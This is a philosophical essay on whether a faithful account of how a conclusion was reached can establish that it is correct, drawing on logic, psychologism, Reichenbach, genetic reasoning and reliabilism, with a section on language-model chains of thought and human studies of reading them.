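# Whether a faithful account of how a conclusion was reached can establish that it is correct

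## How a conclusion was reached and whether it is correct: two questions

An account of reasoning describes how a person or a machine reached a conclusion. Doctors give such accounts when they explain a diagnosis, witnesses give them in court, and many computer programs now print one beside each answer. The account may be accurate or inaccurate, and the conclusion may be true or false. Logic and epistemology, the theory of knowledge, address how the accuracy of the account bears on the truth of the conclusion. This has also become a practical question, because people often judge a program's answer by reading the reasoning printed with it.

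### A right answer from a wrong rule

A teacher asks a pupil to reduce the fraction 16/64. The pupil crosses out the 6 on top and the 6 underneath and writes 1/4. When the teacher asks how he did it, he says he crossed out the sixes. His account is accurate, and 1/4 is the right answer, since 16 goes into 64 four times.

The method is wrong, though. Reducing a fraction means dividing the top and bottom by the same number, and crossing out the sixes does not do that, because the 6 in 16 stands for six and the 6 in 64 stands for sixty. If the same pupil is given 13/34, he will cross out the threes and write 1/4 again. His report of what he did will be as accurate as his first, but the answer will be wrong, since 13/34 is about 0.38. Trivial cases aside, MathWorld's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists only four proper fractions with two-digit tops and bottoms for which the trick works.

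Adults can let the error pass too. In a foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story from a book by Haim Shapira. While teaching probability to engineering students, Shapira arrived at 16/64, cancelled the sixes and got the correct answer, 1/4. No student commented for more than a minute and a half. Some may have taken it for a joke, but a right answer also removes the usual reason to recheck the steps.

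The pupil's reply to his teacher is a *process description*, a statement of the mental or computational events that led to a conclusion. It is also a *faithful account*, because it accurately describes what produced his answer. An account can be faithful even when the reasoning it describes is poor. For example, someone who picked her lottery numbers from her children's birthdays gives a faithful account if she says so. A *correct conclusion* is a true one, so 1/4 is correct for 16/64 and incorrect for 13/34.

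The remaining terms come from logic and apply to arguments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* defines an argument as a set of statements (the premises) that serve as grounds for affirming another (the conclusion). A *valid inference* is a step whose conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. The premises need not actually be true. One example in the same encyclopedia's *Validity and Soundness* starts from two absurd premises, that every toaster is made of gold and that anything made of gold is a time-travel device, and concludes that every toaster is a time-travel device. The inference is valid because anyone who accepted the premises would have to accept the conclusion. In another example, the premises are that every pope lives at the Vatican and that John Paul II lives there, and the conclusion is that he is a pope. All three statements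 were true in his lifetime, but the inference is invalid, because the same pattern would lead to the false conclusion that a Swiss Guard who lives there is a pope. A *sound argument* has valid inferences and true premises, so its conclusion is true.

The pupil's report, "I crossed out the sixes", describes what he did. To assess whether his reasoning is sound, the teacher first has to turn the report into an argument about numbers: 16/64 has a 6 above and a 6 below, therefore it equals 1/4. This inference is invalid, since 13/34 has a 3 above and a 3 below but does not equal 1/4. Adding the pupil's rule as a premise, that removing a shared digit leaves the value of a fraction unchanged, would make the inference valid, but the argument would still be unsound because the rule is false.

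### Three strengths of "establish"

Suppose a small museum is open every Saturday and Sunday and closed on weekdays, and a visitor wants to know whether it is open today. If she knows these hours and knows that today is Saturday, her evidence guarantees that it is open. If she knows only that the car park is full, and that the museum is open on nine in ten days when the car park is full, her evidence makes it probable that the museum is open but does not guarantee it. Seeing a light in an upstairs window might raise the chance only from two in seven, the figure for a day picked at random, to two in five. She then has some evidence that the museum is open, but it is still more likely to be closed.

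P(C) is the probability of a conclusion C before the evidence E comes in, and P(C | E) is its probability given E. E guarantees C when C cannot be false while E is true. E makes C probable when P(C | E) is above a chosen threshold, such as one half. E gives some evidence for C when P(C | E) is greater than P(C). The entry *Confirmation Theory* in The Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2005) calls making a hypothesis probable "absolute" confirmation and raising its probability "incremental" confirmation. Seeing one black raven may raise the probability that all ravens are black, but it does not generally make that hypothesis probable. If evidence lowers a conclusion's probability from 95 to 90 per cent, the conclusion is still probable even though the evidence counts against it.

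Outside mathematics, people mostly have to rely on the weaker kinds of support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) points out that even extensive and truthful evidence can lead to a mistaken conclusion, and gives missed diagnoses and judicial errors as examples.

The pupil gave a faithful account for both fractions but was wrong about one, so a faithful account does not guarantee a correct conclusion. This counterexample does not rule out weaker claims. People who can describe accurately what they did may be right more often than people who cannot, but someone would have to find that out by counting cases, because it does not follow from the meaning of "accurate".

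### The possible cases

An account can be faithful or not, it can offer a sound argument or not, and its conclusion can be true or false. In each example below, someone has concluded that the weekend museum is open.

| The account | Conclusion true | Conclusion false |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, with a sound argument | Ana reasons that the museum opens every Saturday and that today is Saturday. She reports just that. | Impossible |
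| Faithful, without a sound argument | On a Saturday, Ben infers from the full car park that the museum is open. He says so. | Ben does the same on a Monday, when the cars belong to people at a market. |
| Unfaithful, with a sound argument | Cleo has it from a friend that the museum is open. She claims to have worked it out from the opening days and the calendar. | Impossible |
| Unfaithful, without a sound argument | On a Saturday, Dev guesses. He claims to have inferred it from the full car park. | Dev guesses on a Monday and tells the same story. |

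The row "Without a sound argument" includes different kinds of account. Ben's inference is invalid because a full car park does not guarantee that the museum is open, though it may make that likely. An account that says only "I guessed" belongs in the same row because it contains no argument. So a reader who finds no sound argument has not shown that the conclusion is false, or even unlikely.

The two impossible cells pair a sound argument with a false conclusion. Suppose a burst pipe keeps the museum closed one Saturday. Then the premise that it opens every Saturday is false, so Ana's argument is not sound. The definition of soundness alone rules out both cells, so it makes no difference that Ana reasoned this way and Cleo didn't.

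Anyone who hears Ana's faithful account and knows that its premises are true has a conclusive reason to believe that the museum is open. But that reason consists of the opening days and the date, and Cleo's mother gets exactly the same reason from a false story. The story may mislead her into thinking that Cleo checks calendars, and she will not know which friend to ask next time. Still, her grounds for thinking the museum is open today are as good as if Cleo had told the truth about herself.

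### Language models and the text before the answer

The same two questions arise for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers tune the computation by training the model on a vast quantity of writing. A *chain of thought* is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Users can prompt a model to write one by telling it to think step by step, and developers now train models to do so, because it often improves the answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A typical model writes that it needs the third side, applies the Pythagorean theorem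 to get √169 = 13, and adds 5 + 12 + 13 to reach 30 cm. These steps are ordinary mathematics and prove that the perimeter is 30 cm, so a reader can easily take the text as a proof. A reader can just as easily take it as a record of how the model reached its answer, because it is in the first person, runs in order and comes before the answer, as thinking would.

Anyone who knows the theorem can confirm the proof without learning what happened inside the model. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects what the model relied on (researchers have rival technical definitions), from validity, which is whether the steps are correct and consistent. It adds that a faithful text can still be incorrect. Common training methods also give no special reason to expect valid steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully,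 Iyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that in prominent published training recipes, developers reward the model mainly for a right final answer. A bad derivation that ends in the right answer can therefore earn the same reward as a good one.

Researchers often treat a model's chain of thought as a record of its computation. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025 and judged that 21.7 per cent based a method or a safety claim on that assumption. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did so. These figures are estimates, because a language model classified the papers from excerpts.

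Readers do poorly when tested directly on the record of a model's reasoning. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took chains of thought on simple arithmetic problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence to see whether it changed. They then showed 80 graduates four earlier sentences and asked which one's deletion had changed the later sentence. The participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The test was hard, since in one question the influential sentence was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, which few people would pick as the source of "Each sprint is 60 meters." A deletion that changes a later sentence also need not change the answer. Still, educated readers could barely tell which sentences in school arithmetic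 solutions had influenced later ones.

The evidence on reading the text as a proof is more mixed. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave school leavers hard science problems with a model's answers, half of them wrong. Readers who saw the full chain of thought accepted 75.0 per cent of the right answers, against 60.4 per cent for readers who saw only the answer. For wrong answers the figures were 54.0 and 54.2 per cent respectively. Palod and colleagues conclude that the text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but in their data acceptance of wrong answers barely changed. With 25 people in each group, the gain on right answers is also a rough estimate. No sound argument has a false conclusion, so each chain of thought that led to a wrong answer either contained a flaw or failed to support that answer,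 yet readers who saw the full text still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

Missing steps seem especially easy to overlook. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in explanations of moral judgements and showed one explanation to each of 800 people. About two thirds of readers flagged an error when the explanation contradicted itself or included an invented detail, but only 39 per cent did when it lacked a needed step. When the explanation had no errors, 15.5 per cent still flagged one. Trust in the model correlated strongly with agreement with its verdict (0.82), though trust also fell when the flaws were blatant.

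Readers did much better in an experiment that Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) report in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*. The 50 participants found the faulty step in 95.5 per cent of the plain chains of thought that contained a planted error, and wrongly reported an error in only 7.7 per cent of the correct ones. The problems were easier and the texts ran to about four steps, which probably explains much of the difference. People can use a chain of thought as a proof when it is short and they know the subject. Users of the leading commercial models often cannot do this because, as Palod and colleagues note, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what looks like a summary instead of the full text.

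### What could join the two questions

Getting from "this is how the answer came about" to "the answer is true" takes an added statement that connects a fact about the process to the truth of the conclusion. Call it a *linking premise*. There are three main candidates:

- The process is reliable, meaning that it yields true conclusions much more often than false ones over a stated range of cases.
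- The reported steps, read as an argument, pass a check: the inferences are valid and the premises are true.
- Someone has proved that the procedure always gives right answers.

Checking the steps works equally well on Ana's report and on Cleo's, but a reliability figure or a proof about a procedure is useful only if the person actually followed that procedure. For example, Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides both the top and bottom of a fraction such as 16/64, and dividing both by that number always reduces the fraction correctly. If the pupil says he used Euclid's algorithm but actually crossed out the sixes, the proof that the algorithm works doesn't support his answer.

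## Why a description of thinking does not set the standard of correctness

A conclusion does not follow from a report if the conclusion can be false while the report is true. Ben's report about the full car park is accurate both on the Monday when the museum is closed and on the Saturday when it is open, so it does not establish that the museum is open.

The same test works for almost any description of a reasoning process. The inference from the description to the conclusion is valid only if the conclusion could not be false while the description is true. But the description is about the reasoner and the conclusion is usually about something else, which could normally be different even if the reasoner were the same. Adding detail to the description does not change this. A complete recording of the events in Ben's brain on Saturday would also fit a Monday on which he was outside a closed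 museum and the same events took place in his brain.

Ana's report does not establish that her conclusion is correct either, even though it contains a sound argument. She reports that she *thought* the museum opens every Saturday, which does not imply that it does.

The weakest premise that, together with D, guarantees C is the conditional "if D, then C", because D and a premise L together guarantee C exactly when L alone guarantees that conditional. In Ben's case, the conditional is "if Ben reasoned today from a full car park, the museum is open today". This is a claim about the museum as well as about Ben, so nobody could confirm it by studying only Ben. A record of his thoughts on one day is also not enough to establish that D makes C probable, because that depends on how often the museum is open when he reasons this way.

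Arithmetic needs a slightly different test. The museum might have been closed, but 16/64 could not have been anything other than 1/4. A statement that cannot be false follows, under the definition of a valid inference, from any premise, including "it is raining in Lisbon". Logicians usually avoid this result by looking at the pattern of an inference instead of the single instance. The pattern here is "the pupil crossed out the shared digit in *x* and wrote *y*, therefore *x* equals *y*". It fails for 13/34, so the pupil's report does not prove that 16/64 is 1/4.

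### Two apparent exceptions

Some conclusions are about the process itself. If a calculator displayed 56 after someone keyed in 7 × 8, then it displayed a two-digit number. If Ben reasoned from the full car park, then he had noticed the car park. These inferences are valid without a linking premise, so the argument above applies only to conclusions that go beyond what the description covers. "7 × 8 = 56" is such a conclusion, because a faulty calculator might have displayed 54, and the same pattern of inference would then have led to "7 × 8 = 54".

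Some conclusions combine a claim about what someone thought with a claim about the world. For example, "Ben thought the museum was open" implies that either Ben thought so or the museum is open. The first half is enough to make this conclusion true, so someone who infers it from the report of Ben's thought learns nothing about whether the museum is open.

The other apparent exception comes from certain verbs. If Ana *proved* that the museum is open, then it is open, because nobody can prove a falsehood. "Saw that", "realised" and "remembered" work the same way. A speaker who uses one of these verbs both describes a mental event and endorses its result. Saying that Ana "wrote down what she took to be a proof" describes the event without implying that the museum is open. Someone has to check the steps to justify saying that she proved it.

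Even the word "infer" can imply that a conclusion is true. Evnine's *Frege on the Relations between Logic and Thought* explains that Gottlob Frege, the German founder of modern logic, held that people can infer only from propositions they know to be true. In that usage, "Ana inferred that the museum is open" implies that the museum is open. Frege allowed that people can derive consequences "in a purely formal way" from propositions nobody has verified, but he did not count this as inference.

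Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, hold that knowing something is itself a state of mind. On their view, "Ana knows that the museum is open" describes her mind and also guarantees that the museum is open. This is probably a real exception, but not a useful one, because a listener who doubts that the museum is open has just as much reason to doubt that Ana knows it is.

### The psychologism dispute

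The argument so far depends on the assumption that what makes an inference valid is separate from how people actually infer. *Psychologism* is the view that the laws of logic are, or rest on, psychological laws of thinking. If it is right, a good enough description of human thinking would also settle which inferences are valid.

According to Martin Kusch's *Psychologism* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johann Eduard Erdmann coined the term "psychologism" in 1870 to criticise another philosopher, Eduard Beneke. Kusch places the height of the dispute in the German-speaking countries between 1890 and 1914. Academic jobs were also at stake. According to Kusch's *Psychologism, History of*, experimental psychologists held one full professorship of philosophy in Germany in 1873 and ten of the 44 in 1913. He counts more than 130 philosophers whom others accused of psychologism.

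Both sides drew on John Stuart Mill's *System of Logic* (1843). Mill treated the principle of non-contradiction, that a statement and its denial are not both true, as a generalisation from experience. He thought it rests on the fact that belief and disbelief are mental states that exclude each other. Yet in the same book he insisted that propositions are about things, not our ideas of them.

Kusch reconstructs five arguments that philosophers of the time regarded as psychologistic. Who really held them was itself a matter of dispute, but he thinks these attributions reasonable:

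1. Psychology studies all laws of thought. Logic studies some laws of thought. So logic is part of psychology. (Theodor Lipps and Gerardus Heymans)
2. A discipline that prescribes what people ought to do must rest on a science that describes and explains. Logic prescribes how to think, and the only science that could serve as its basis is psychology. So logic rests on psychology. (Wilhelm Wundt)
3. Logic is the theory of judgements, concepts and inferences. These are mental entities, and psychology covers all mental entities. So logic is part of psychology. (Wilhelm Jerusalem and Christoph Sigwart)
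4. The test of a logical truth is a feeling of self-evidence. That feeling is a mental experience. So logic is about a mental experience. (Theodor Elsenhans)
5. People cannot conceive of a different logic. The limits of what they can conceive are mental limits. So logic is relative to the thinking of the human species. (Benno Erdmann, not the Erdmann who coined the term)

The argument about "laws of thought" relies on an ambiguity in the word "law", which Frege pointed out in the foreword to his *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (Basic Laws of Arithmetic, 1893). A law can describe what happens, as the laws of physics do, or prescribe what people should do, as moral laws do. Logical laws are laws of thought only in the prescriptive sense.

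Frege thought that the laws of logic describe as well as prescribe. They describe how the truth of some statements depends on the truth of others. Löwenstein (2019), in *Gesetze des Denkens?* ("Laws of Thought?"), gives the example that whenever *p* and "if *p*, then *q*" are both true, *q* is true as well. This law about truth grounds a rule for thinkers that whoever takes the first two to be true should take *q* to be true. Frege thought that any true descriptive law can serve as a prescription in this way. Someone who wants the truth about falling bodies, for example, should think in accordance with the law of gravity. A psychological law can ground a rule too, but Frege thought it would be useful only to people who want to stay in line with the average person.

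Frege's main charge was that his opponents confused being true with being taken to be true. Psychological laws state the conditions under which people accept a judgement, and those conditions can hold when the judgement is false. Frege's example was the principle of identity, which he read as "every object is identical with itself". A psychological logician, he wrote, would have to read it as a statement that people in 1893 cannot acknowledge an object as different from itself. Evnine objects that the date is unfair, because a scientist whose evidence about gold stops today still means her law to cover tomorrow's gold. But even without the date, the psychological reading is about what people can acknowledge rather than about objects. Similarly, 13/34 would still not equal 1/4 even if every pupil in a school believed the cancelling rule and could not doubt it.

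*Frege on Judgement and the Judging Agent* (van der Schaar, 2018) quotes a draft letter in which Frege agreed that judging is an inner mental process. He denied only that the truth of what someone judges depends on the person judging. He went further in an 1897 draft, excerpted in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, writing that it would be as absurd to call the movements of molecules in his brain true as to call an eddy in a river true. Two eddies also cannot contradict each other. Truth and contradiction belong to what a person thinks, which a description of the events alone leaves out.

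Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, made the most widely discussed attack on the view that logic belongs to psychology. The first volume of his *Logical Investigations* (1900) contains answers to most of Kusch's five arguments. Husserl argued that rules for regulating thought need not rest on psychology, because purely theoretical logic can supply their basis. If logic belonged to psychology because judging and inferring are mental, mathematics would belong to it too, because calculating is mental. He also pointed out that one person may find a statement self-evident while another finds its denial self-evident, in which case one of them is wrong. Finally, he argued that Erdmann was inconsistent in treating the laws of logic as psychological while saying that people cannot imagine alternatives to them, since people can always imagine alternatives to a psychological law.

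Husserl also argued directly that logical laws differ in kind from psychological ones. Psychological laws are vague and logical laws are exact. Psychological laws rest on experience and are only probable, whereas people can know logical laws with certainty and without observation. Löwenstein finds one argument at the core of both Husserl's and Frege's case:

1. Logical laws hold necessarily.
2. Empirical laws do not hold necessarily.
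3. Psychological laws are empirical laws.
4. So logical laws are not psychological laws.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Erdmann rejected the first because he held that logical laws are necessary only for human beings as they have been so far. Husserl objected in 1900 that this makes truth relative to a species, which he considered absurd. He argued that non-contradiction is part of what "true" means, so the same judgement cannot be true for one species and false for another. Erdmann replied in 1907 that people know only from experience that they think and how they think. He added that human thinking developed out of simpler forms and might develop further, so nobody can rule out a kind of thinking with other norms.

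Other contemporaries complained that Husserl was assuming what he had to prove. Paul Natorp observed in 1901 that relativism refutes itself only for people who already accept that logic is objective, which the sceptic denies. Moritz Schlick reversed the argument from exactness in 1910. He argued that since judgements and inferences come from psychological processes and logical rules are exact, one could equally well conclude that some psychological laws are exact. Later critics agreed with both. Jack Meiland pointed out in 1977 that a relativist who speaks only of "true for humans" and "true for Martians" does not contradict himself when the two differ.

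Husserl also argued that if the laws of the syllogism were laws of thought, nobody would ever commit a fallacy. Two replies weaken this argument. Heymans replied that people who reason badly have misunderstood their premises and then followed the laws correctly. Evnine adds that a psychological law of inference could be an idealisation with exceptions in practice, like other empirical laws.

Sukale (1988), in *Logik und Psychologismus*, concludes that psychologism survived the criticisms of both Frege and Husserl and remains a viable, if perhaps unattractive, option. Kusch attributes the end of the dispute to the First World War rather than to either side winning the argument. During the war, public attacks on colleagues came to seem improper, and psychologists turned to training and testing soldiers.

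### Quine reopens the question

The American philosopher W. V. Quine revived psychologism. In 1951 he argued that beliefs face experience as a connected web. When an observation conflicts with the web, people can restore consistency by changing any of many beliefs, and no statement is immune to revision, including the laws of logic. This also rejects the premise that logical laws hold necessarily. His 1968 Vienna lecture was subtitled "The Case for Psychologism". In it he said that sensory stimulation is all the evidence anyone has had for a picture of the world, and asked why we should not study how people actually build that picture and settle for psychology.

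Quine applied this to at least one logical law, that "*p* or *q*" follows from *p*. He suggested that people learn this law when they learn the word "or", because they find that speakers disposed to assent to *p* are also disposed to assent to "*p* or *q*".

Willard (1989), in *The Case Against Quine's Case for Psychologism*, challenges anyone to produce a professionally acceptable proof of a logical law from psychological facts. Quine's own textbook contains none. For example, his proof that what holds of everything holds of each thing does not mention speakers or their dispositions. Quine takes any collection of objects and any property. If everything in the collection has the property, then each object has it. If not everything does, the "if" part of the law is false and the law holds trivially.

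This is a strong objection to the claim that logic is *about* thinking, but a weaker one to a subtler version that Meiland offered on Erdmann's behalf. The laws of planetary motion are true because of gravity, although they are not about gravity. The laws of logic might likewise be true because of how minds work, although they are not about minds. Quine's textbook proof cannot rule this out, because it uses some logical laws, such as reasoning by cases, to establish another.

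In Frege and Husserl's alternative, logic concerns timeless objects that are neither physical nor mental, but they then had to explain how a human mind can grasp such objects. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) lists this difficulty among the main arguments for psychologism. Löwenstein thinks it is serious because people cannot follow rules they have no way of recognising. He tries to keep the necessity of logic without the timeless objects. He argues that anyone who criticises and revises beliefs rationally, even in Quine's way, must already rely on some logical laws to tell that two beliefs conflict.

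The question of what grounds the laws of logic therefore remains open, but the argument about Ben does not depend on the answer. Suppose Benno Erdmann was right that the laws of logic describe how humans think. An accurate report of one person's thinking would still leave open whether their steps followed those laws, as the pupil's report did. Even steps that follow the laws establish a conclusion only if the premises are true, and whether the museum opens on Mondays does not depend on how anybody thinks.

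### Reichenbach's two contexts

Philosophers of science usually use Hans Reichenbach's terms to distinguish how a conclusion is reached from how it is justified. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Reichenbach observed that actual thinking is vague, jumps about and skips steps that a complete argument would need, so a theory of knowledge that copied it could not be logically complete. He proposed to study a *rational reconstruction* instead, which sets out the logical connections in order. He compared the difference to that between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how they present it to the public. He called the finding the *context of discovery* and the presenting the *context of justification*.

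Many later philosophers have taken Reichenbach's "context of discovery" to mean describing how a scientist reached a claim, and his "context of justification" to mean evaluating whether the claim is justified. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, finds that Reichenbach originally contrasted a description of actual thinking with a description of its tidied public version. This reconstruction has to correspond to the original thinking and keep any logical errors in it. Reichenbach left judging whether the reasoning is valid and reliable to a later "critical task", which he placed in neither context.

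The pupil's fraction fits this scheme. A psychologist might report that the pupil glanced at the sixes, remembered a classmate's trick and crossed them out. The reconstruction omits the glance and the classmate and states the pupil's rule, which is that shared digits can be removed. This makes the mistake much easier to see but doesn't correct it. The critical task begins only when the teacher tests the rule on 13/34.

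Reichenbach also wrote that the reconstruction replaces actual thinking with operations that can be shown to be valid, which is hard to reconcile with keeping the errors. Aufrecht accounts for this by calling the reconstruction a mixture of description and evaluation that is mostly description. If she is right, even a well-organised argument that matches what a scientist had in mind still has to be assessed for correctness.

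After the historian Thomas Kuhn's work in the 1960s, some philosophers abandoned the distinction because it seemed to exclude history from the study of science. Harvey Siegel defended it in *Justification, Discovery and the Naturalizing of Epistemology* (1980) against direct attacks and against naturalists who would merge the theory of knowledge with psychology. In its simplest form, which Aufrecht quotes from Thomas Sturm and Gerd Gigerenzer, the distinction is between asking how someone came to accept a claim and asking whether the claim is justified. Critics who think history helps to answer the second question can still accept that the two questions differ, but they have to explain how the history bears on justification.

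### What follows and what to infer

A description of thinking does not settle what follows from what. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that logic does not settle how people should think either. Implication is a relation between statements, whereas inference is something people do when they change their beliefs. Löwenstein's rule above, that whoever accepts *p* and "if *p*, then *q*" should accept *q*, leans towards the view Harman rejected.

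Suppose Ana arrives on the Saturday of the burst pipe and finds the doors locked. Her beliefs about the opening days and the date still imply that the museum is open, but instead of concluding that it is, she should give up her belief that it opens every Saturday. As Harman (1984) points out in *Logic and Reasoning*, modus ponens (the principle that *q* follows from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*") has no exceptions, but a rule to believe whatever one's beliefs imply would have many.

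Absurd conclusions are only one source of exceptions. Every belief implies endless trivialities, and a person who tried to store them all would have no room for anything else. People also cannot always avoid inconsistency. Someone who discovers a paradox in her beliefs may not have time to work out which one to drop, and Harman thinks she may sensibly tolerate the contradiction for a while and keep it isolated.

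Uncertainty adds another exception. A set of statements implies their conjunction, the single statement that all of them are true. If ten independent statements each have a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. Someone who accepts each statement and validly infers the conjunction therefore believes something that is probably false.

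Harman allowed that logic is relevant to reasoning. *Change in View* (1986) includes a principle that the immediate implications of a person's beliefs *can* be a reason to believe something, though there may be stronger reasons against believing it. His account also covers only part of what people call reasoning. When a mathematician assumes a theorem is false in order to derive a contradiction, logic governs every step, but she is not revising her beliefs as she goes. In the 1984 paper, Harman admitted to feeling, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have some special role in reasoning. He looked for that role in the way implication contributes to explanation, and reported that the attempt had failed.

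## Arguing from a reliable process to a true conclusion

Logic textbooks warn against the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of judging a belief by where it came from. The usual reason is that the truth of a belief depends only on its content. If the museum is open, Ben's belief that it is open is true whether he got it from the car park, a friend or a dream. Yet people trust a good thermometer because of how it produces its readings, and this seems reasonable.

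The philosopher Kevin Klement, in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002), argues against rejecting all genetic reasoning, by which he means any argument for or against a belief based on how it came about. He agrees that much of it is bad. For example, a politician who supports gun control even though it costs her donations may deserve credit for courage, but her courage doesn't show that she is right about guns, because nothing connects the origin of her view with its truth. Klement describes several other arguments that do supply such a connection.

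### Klement's arguments from origin to truth

In the simplest argument, the fact itself helps to cause the belief:

1. Ana believes that the museum is open.
2. Her belief results from a chain of causes that includes the museum's being open.
3. So her belief is true.

This argument is deductively valid, because the museum's being open cannot have caused anything unless the museum was open. But for the same reason, nobody can establish the second premise without first establishing that the museum is open, and anyone who has established that no longer needs the argument. Klement concedes that the argument is somewhat vulnerable to the charge of begging the question, or assuming what it is supposed to show.

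Another argument relies on a reliable process:

1. Ana believes that the museum is open.
2. Her belief results from looking at a large object nearby in good light.
3. That process is highly reliable.
4. So her belief is probably true.

This argument is inductive. People with good eyesight sometimes misread what they see, so the premises could be true and the conclusion false. But the premises do not assume that the museum is open, so they can persuade someone who doubts it. The second premise is a process description, and the argument fails if Ana's account of how she formed her belief is unfaithful. The third is the linking premise, which needs evidence of its own.

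Klement also allows for a belief whose cause is only a sign of the fact. The full car park caused Ben to believe that the museum is open, and the museum is open on nine in ten days when the car park is full, so his belief is probably true.

People often don't know how a belief arose, so Klement adds versions of the first two arguments that infer the cause as the best explanation of the belief. He imagines being sure that the 2004 Summer Olympics will take place in Athens without remembering how he learned it. He knows he rarely forms such beliefs by guessing. The best explanation is that he read it in a newspaper or learned it in some similarly reliable way, so it is probably true. In the other version, the best explanation of the belief is the fact itself. Some people argue, for instance, that nearly everyone believes in physical objects because physical objects cause those beliefs. Klement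 does not endorse this argument, but he thinks its form is legitimate.

Inferring a fact as the best explanation of a belief begs the question less than starting from the fact as the belief's known cause, because both sides can agree that the belief exists. It may still be hard to show that the fact is the best explanation without assuming the fact. The conclusion is also no longer certain, because the best explanation anyone has thought of may be false. If all the candidates are poor, even the best may be improbable.

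### Yudkowsky's question

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), asks what could make it rational to assign a probability to a belief, other than the systematic reliability of the process that produced it. His example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone who gets a move from Deep Blue cannot examine all the continuations the program searched, but she can understand how it searches and trust the move for that reason.

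One answer to his question is that people can also check the reasons for a belief, such as the museum's opening days and the date, even if the person who gave them is unreliable. Yudkowsky allows for this by distinguishing the original cause of a belief from all the evidence now known for and against it. The chemist August Kekulé reportedly first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but chemists now have so much experimental evidence for the ring that the dream no longer matters. Yudkowsky advises giving priority to technical arguments where they exist and otherwise paying attention to sources.

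He could reply that checking reasons is itself a process, so its results deserve only as much trust as the checker. Klement describes a mathematician who finishes an intricate proof of a surprising theorem and wonders whether he really proved it. He reassures himself by recalling that he is good at constructing proofs and rarely makes mistakes. If he then remembers that he worked under great stress or pressure to publish, the reassurance weakens, but the soundness of the proof does not change.

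Confidence in a check therefore depends on how reliable the checker is. But not every belief can require an argument that its source is reliable, because each such argument would require another about the reliability of whoever produced it, and so on without end.

### Process reliabilism

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman avoided this regress by requiring only that the process be reliable, whether or not the believer can show it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), a belief is justified under his 1979 theory, *process reliabilism*, if a reliable process produced it. If that process is inference, the starting beliefs must also be justified, and the inference must usually lead to true conclusions when those beliefs are true. Goldman left the required success rate vague, but it is well above 50 per cent and may be below 100 per cent.

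One example in favour of the theory is Arthur, who has good reason to believe two things that together imply a third. If he comes to believe the third by wishful thinking, his belief is not justified, even though he could have reached it by a good argument. So how a belief was formed can affect whether it is justified, even when it doesn't affect whether the belief is true.

Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. BonJour thought this belief unjustified despite its reliable source. Goldman later replied that people judge a belief by comparing its source with lists of good and bad processes built up from experience, and that clairvoyance resembles the bad ones.

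Whoever is right about Norman, a bystander who had recorded and checked Norman's past beliefs would have an excellent reason to believe that the President is in New York. The bystander can therefore argue from a reliable process to a true conclusion even if reliabilism is the wrong theory of justification. Norman cannot make this argument, because he has no evidence that his power is reliable.

### Which process?

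A success rate belongs to a type of process, which can occur many times, and every event belongs to many types. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe a woman named Smith who looks out of a window, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple near the house. The events in her brain happen only once, so they have no success rate of their own. They are an instance of forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, but also of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable because most solid obstructions are not made of glass. The *generality problem* is to say which type's success rate determines how reliably she formed her belief.

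The pupil who reduced 16/64 by crossing out the sixes has the same problem, and here it is possible to count. Suppose the top of a fraction has the digits *a* and *b*, the bottom has the digits *b* and *c*, all the digits are from 1 to 9, and the fraction is less than one. There are 360 such fractions: 324 in which *a* is smaller than *b*, and 36 in which *a* and *b* are equal and *c* is larger. The pupil's rule gives *a*/*c*, which is correct only if

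9*ac* + *bc* = 10*ab*.

Only four of the 360 fractions satisfy this equation: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. But that rate depends on how we describe what he did.

| What the pupil did | Possible cases | Right answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed out a shared digit | 360 | 4 | 1.1% |
| Crossed out a shared 6 | 48 | 2 | 4.2% |
| Crossed out the sixes in a fraction with 16 on top | 9 | 1 | 11.1% |
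| Crossed out the sixes in 16/64 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

All four descriptions are accurate, so requiring a faithful account does not help us choose between them. The process in the last description has a perfect success rate, but that is useless to someone who wants to know whether 16/64 equals 1/4, because she would have to work that out first to learn the rate.

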